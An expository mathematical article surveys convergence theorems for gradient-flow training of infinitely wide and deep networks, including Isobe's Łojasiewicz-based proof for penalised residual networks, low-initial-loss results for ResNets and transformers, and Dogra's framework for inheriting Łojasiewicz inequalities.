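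Chizat and Bach show how spreading out the initial neurons avoids such traps. Suppose that multiplying u by r multiplies φ by r², and that the initial neurons surround the origin. Near a stationary distribution that is not optimal, F' is negative in some directions, and neurons pointing in those directions grow exponentially and push the distribution away. Some neurons always point in those directions, because the flow can deform the surface they form around the origin but cannot tear it. So if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. A similar theorem covers sigmoid units. For ReLU units, they had to change the parameterisation because the usual one does not give a well-defined flow.

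If the linear neurons start evenly spread on the unit circle, we can solve the flow exactly. The circle stretches along the line a = b and shrinks along a = −b by the same factor. The flow stops when this factor reaches about 2.06, where the loss is zero.

In general, however, the theorem assumes convergence. Chizat and Bach explain that proving it would require a Łojasiewicz inequality and trajectories that stay in a compact set, and that they knew of no general result for their non-convex setting. The usual way to prove such an inequality in infinite dimensions requires the second derivative of the loss to have a finite-dimensional kernel. When a network with infinitely many neurons fits n examples exactly, the loss is flat to second order in all but finitely many directions, so the kernel is infinite-dimensional.

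### Isobe's convergence theorem

Isobe (2023), in *A Convergence Result of a Continuous Model of Deep Learning*, proved convergence for a deep model with a weight penalty. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input. If there are infinitely many layers and each correction is infinitely small, depth becomes a continuous variable s between 0 and 1, and an input x(0) passes through the network according to

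dx/ds = ∫φ(x, u)dμ_s(u).

Here μ_s is the distribution of neurons in layer s, and x(1) is the output. Training minimises

J(μ) = mean of ℓ(x(1), y) + (ε/2) ∫₀¹ ∫‖u‖² dμ_s(u)ds,

where ℓ is the loss on one example with label y. The second term is an L² penalty, close to weight decay.

The distance between two networks is the root mean square, over all layers, of the Wasserstein distances between corresponding layers. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that this distance compares neurons only at the same depth and allows no movement between layers. In the gradient flow for this distance, a neuron in layer s follows

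u' = −εu − mean of D_uφ(x(s), u)ᵀp(s),

where p(s) is the error signal that backpropagation computes at depth s.

Isobe assumes that φ and ℓ are analytic, which excludes ReLU, and that the data are bounded. Isobe also bounds the growth of φ, which excludes a standard unit c·tanh(ax + b) with a trainable output weight c, because its derivative with respect to a grows in proportion to c. Isobe's example is φ = tanh(u₁x + u₂) − tanh(u₃x + u₄), whose output weights are fixed at 1 and −1.

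The initial weights must be bounded and their distribution must vary smoothly with depth. An infinitely wide network meets this condition if all layers start from the same bounded distribution. At finite width, drawing each layer's weights separately makes them jump from layer to layer, so the condition fails.

The most restrictive assumption concerns the penalty. The neurons in layer s all move downhill on the same function of u, whose Hessian is

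εI + mean of Σ p_i(s) D_u²φ_i(x(s), u).

Isobe assumes that a uniform bound on the curvature of φ and on the error signal keeps all eigenvalues of this matrix above some a > 0, for every network whose weights are not too large. If φ is linear in u, the second term is zero and any ε > 0 works. Otherwise, for given initial weights, a strong enough penalty works. Isobe's explicit sufficient condition is extremely strict. If J starts at 1, ε is 0.1 and the other constants are 1, the bound on the second derivative of φ must be below about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The assumption itself may hold far more widely.

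Under these assumptions, the flow converges to a single critical point of J, even if it starts far from a minimum and J is not convex.

The assumption on the penalty also implies that any two neurons in the same layer approach each other at least as fast as e^(−at). In the limit, all neurons in a layer have the same weights, and the network is equivalent to one with a single neuron per layer. The theorem therefore does not describe wide layers whose neurons learn different features. Only the few tanh units that one "neuron" u can contain, as in Isobe's example, can learn different features.

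### The steps of the proof

Since J never increases, the mean of ‖u‖² over all layers stays below 2J(μ(0))/ε. The individual weights also stay bounded, because the term −εu is larger in size than the error signal when u is large.

Boundedness is not enough in infinite dimensions, so Isobe also proves compactness. Neighbouring layers receive nearly the same error signal, and within a layer the neurons approach one another. The distance between layers s and r is therefore at most

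e^(−at)·(their initial distance) + (C/a)|s − r|.

This bound keeps the distributions smooth across depth for all time, so the set of networks along the trajectory is relatively compact. The limit set is therefore non-empty, and it consists of critical points.

Next comes the Łojasiewicz–Simon inequality. Near each critical point μ* whose value of J is no higher than at the start,

|∂J|(μ) ≥ c|J(μ) − J(μ*)|^(1−θ), with 0 < θ ≤ 1/2,

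where the slope |∂J| is the root mean square of the neurons' speeds under the flow. To prove it, Isobe labels the neurons and treats their weights as a function of label and depth. Such functions form a Hilbert space, where ordinary derivatives are available.

A remaining difficulty is that the gradient of *J* is not continuously differentiable in this space, because a tiny fraction of the neurons can move very far while the root-mean-square distance stays small. But the gradient is analytic on the smaller space of bounded weights. At the critical point, the second derivative is the sum of a part that is at least *a* in every direction and a compact operator, which can cancel the first part in only finitely many directions. Isobe uses this to reduce the problem to an analytic function of finitely many variables, much as Haraux and Jendoubi did, and then applies Łojasiewicz's original inequality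 to that function.

The finite-length argument then works as it does for a weight vector. Convergence is exponential if θ = 1/2 and otherwise follows a power of t.

Isobe gives an example with φ = u, one input at 0 and ℓ = k(1 + cos x(1)). If every neuron has the same weight z, then

J = k(1 + cos z) + ½εz².

For k = ε, J is proportional to 2 + z⁴/24 near zero, so θ is at most 1/4 and z decays only like t^(−1/2). For k = 2ε, z = 0 is a critical point with J = 4ε, but the minima lie at z ≈ ±1.9, where J ≈ 3.16ε. A flow that starts at z = 0 stays there, so its limit need not be a global minimum.

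### A flow that never settles

Isobe also constructs an analytic network that satisfies every assumption except the one on the penalty, and whose flow does not converge. It has one data point, and φ depends only on u. If all layers start with the same distribution and its mean is zero, these properties persist, and each neuron follows

u' = −f(u) + mean of f over all neurons.

The function f rises, falls and rises again, so neurons at up to three positions can be at equilibrium simultaneously. Isobe adapts a construction by Park and Pego to find a bounded initial distribution, concentrated on separate points, whose flow never converges.

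Every finite-width version of this network that starts in the same way converges, while the infinitely wide one may not. With finitely many neurons, the equation is the gradient flow of an analytic function of finitely many weights. The weights stay bounded because f grows like εu, so they converge by Łojasiewicz's theorem. Theorems about infinite width can therefore fail to describe the final weights of wide finite networks, and vice versa. At infinite width, analyticity does not rule out failure to converge in a compact set, although Chizat and Bach had called such failure unexpected.

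### Global minima from a low initial loss

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, prove a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality near suitable initial weights for the same kind of network, trained without a penalty. The error signal p(s) follows a linear equation backwards through the layers, so it cannot vanish at any depth unless the gradient of the loss at the output is zero. If the neurons are varied enough, the signals from different examples cannot cancel in the weight updates, and the squared slope is at least a constant times the loss.

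This inequality holds only near the initialization. As in Chatterjee's criterion, a low enough initial loss makes the path too short to leave that region, so the flow converges to a global minimum. The width can be finite if it is large enough. The weights may change abruptly from one layer to the next, as they do when each layer is randomly initialized on its own. Barboni and colleagues write that Isobe's critical points must be global minima, but Isobe does not claim this in the current version of the paper, and the cosine example there contradicts it.

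The requirement of a low initial loss is a serious restriction, and with the factor 1/m, extra width does not remove it. For the linear neurons, Chatterjee's criterion becomes

¼·(mean of a² + b²) > |∫ab dμ − 1|.

If the weights start as independent standard normals, the left side is close to ½ and the right side is close to 1 at any large width. The criterion is therefore not met, although the flow still reaches zero loss. With the factor 1/√m, the left side grows with the width.

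### Transformers

Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, extend this theory to attention. A transformer represents its input as a set of vectors called tokens, and an attention layer moves each token according to a weighted average of all of them. In the limit, one distribution describes the tokens and another describes the attention heads in each layer. Their theorem proves exponential convergence to a global minimum if the initial loss is low enough and the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the value matrices is positive at the start. (The tangent kernel measures how a weight update for one example changes the outputs for the others.)

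They also give a condition on the data for such a kernel to be positive. For each training input, let

Λ(q) = log ∫e^⟨q, y⟩ dμ(y),

where μ is now the distribution of its tokens y. No combination of these functions, except the trivial one, may be affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Random tokens from a continuous distribution satisfy this almost surely. Two inputs whose tokens differ only by a common shift violate it, because a shift by k adds just ⟨q, k⟩ to Λ. The number of tokens does not affect the result. The model contains only attention layers with a fixed key matrix and an extra bias in the query, and training follows the exact gradient flow rather than Adam.

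*A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) finds a similar division between shallow and deep models. It proves exponential convergence from any starting point for a single attention layer with a regularised objective, but only a local version of this result for the deep model. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) does not require a low initial loss, and its theory includes a single attention layer. Under non-degeneracy assumptions, it proves that if the flow converges, the limit is a global minimum. Like Chizat and Bach's result, this leaves open whether the flow converges. According to the paper, Huan and Yuan proved convergence to sets of stationary distributions for a simplified attention layer, under additional assumptions.

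| Source | Network | Main conditions | Does the flow converge? | Is the limit a global minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chizat and Bach | two layers | homogeneous units, neurons surround the origin | assumed | yes |
| Isobe | deep residual, with penalty | analytic units, strong enough penalty | proved | not necessarily |
| Barboni and colleagues (2024) | deep residual | varied neurons, low initial loss | proved | yes |
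| Barboni and colleagues (2026) | deep transformer | positive kernel, low initial loss | proved | yes |

### Inheriting the inequality from the problem

A network's loss is usually a simple function of its outputs, but the outputs depend on the weights in a complicated way. In *Man, Machine, and Mathematics*, Dogra (2026) builds a general framework on this separation. A problem has a loss E(g), where g is a candidate solution, such as a function. Dogra calls the problem well-behaved if, among other conditions, E satisfies a Łojasiewicz inequality near the solution. An architecture A turns weights u into a candidate A(u), so the training loss is L(u) = E(A(u)).

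By the chain rule, ∇L = DAᵀ∇E. If the singular values of DAᵀ are all at least s > 0 on the space of candidates, then ‖∇L‖ ≥ s‖∇E‖, and L inherits the inequality directly from E with the same exponent. This condition requires at least as many weights as the space of candidates has dimensions, so it cannot hold with finitely many weights when that space is infinite-dimensional.

For more general architectures, one of Dogra's theorems gives conditions under which L satisfies the inequality near its own critical points, possibly with a different exponent. Some condition on A is necessary even with a single weight u. If E(g) = g² and A(u) = u³, the exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/6, and if A(u) = e^(−1/u²) instead, with A(0) = 0, no positive exponent works. When E and A are both analytic and there are finitely many weights, L is analytic and Łojasiewicz's theorem already provides the inequality.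 Inheriting the inequality from E is therefore most useful for losses that are not analytic.

An inherited inequality also doesn't guarantee that the weights stay bounded. The squared distance to the function x² is a well-behaved loss with exponent 1/2, and a softplus network is analytic. Yet Kranz and colleagues proved that when the network is wide enough and the initial loss is low enough, the weights diverge because no finite weights represent x² exactly.

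The paper's second theorem covers training that stops at a critical point of L before reaching the solution. Under the theorem's assumptions, adding new weights without changing the current output and then continuing training gives a chain of flows that leads to the solution. Dogra presents this as a prototype for a "universal convergence theorem", which would specify when a chosen method can solve a solvable problem. That theorem remains a goal, and Dogra describes the paper's focus as teaching and conjecture rather than proof.

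### Are good update rules gradient flows?

Dogra considers only gradient flows, citing earlier work for the claim that good update rules are equivalent to them. The change-of-metric theorem supports this claim only in a weak sense, because its metric may distort lengths without limit near an equilibrium. A Łojasiewicz inequality for the loss proves convergence only if this distortion stays bounded, which is the angle condition.

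The function that decreases may not be the loss. Momentum and feedback alignment can both increase the loss, so no change of metric makes either a gradient flow of the loss. If "good" means that the rule satisfies the angle condition with the loss, the claim holds in the sense that matters for convergence, but then neither of these rules counts as good.

The same distinction applies to distributions. Suppose that a rule moves each neuron by u' = −G(μ, u), and let the norms below be root mean squares over all neurons. If

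mean of ⟨∇J', G⟩ ≥ c‖∇J'‖·‖G‖

for some c > 0, then Isobe's inequality bounds the length of the path near a limit point, because the inequality concerns only J and not the rule. The compactness proof, however, uses the gradient flow itself, so each new rule needs its own. Settai and colleagues' result on temporal-difference learning needs no Łojasiewicz inequality for the slope, because the noise in their training rule provides a log-Sobolev inequality instead.
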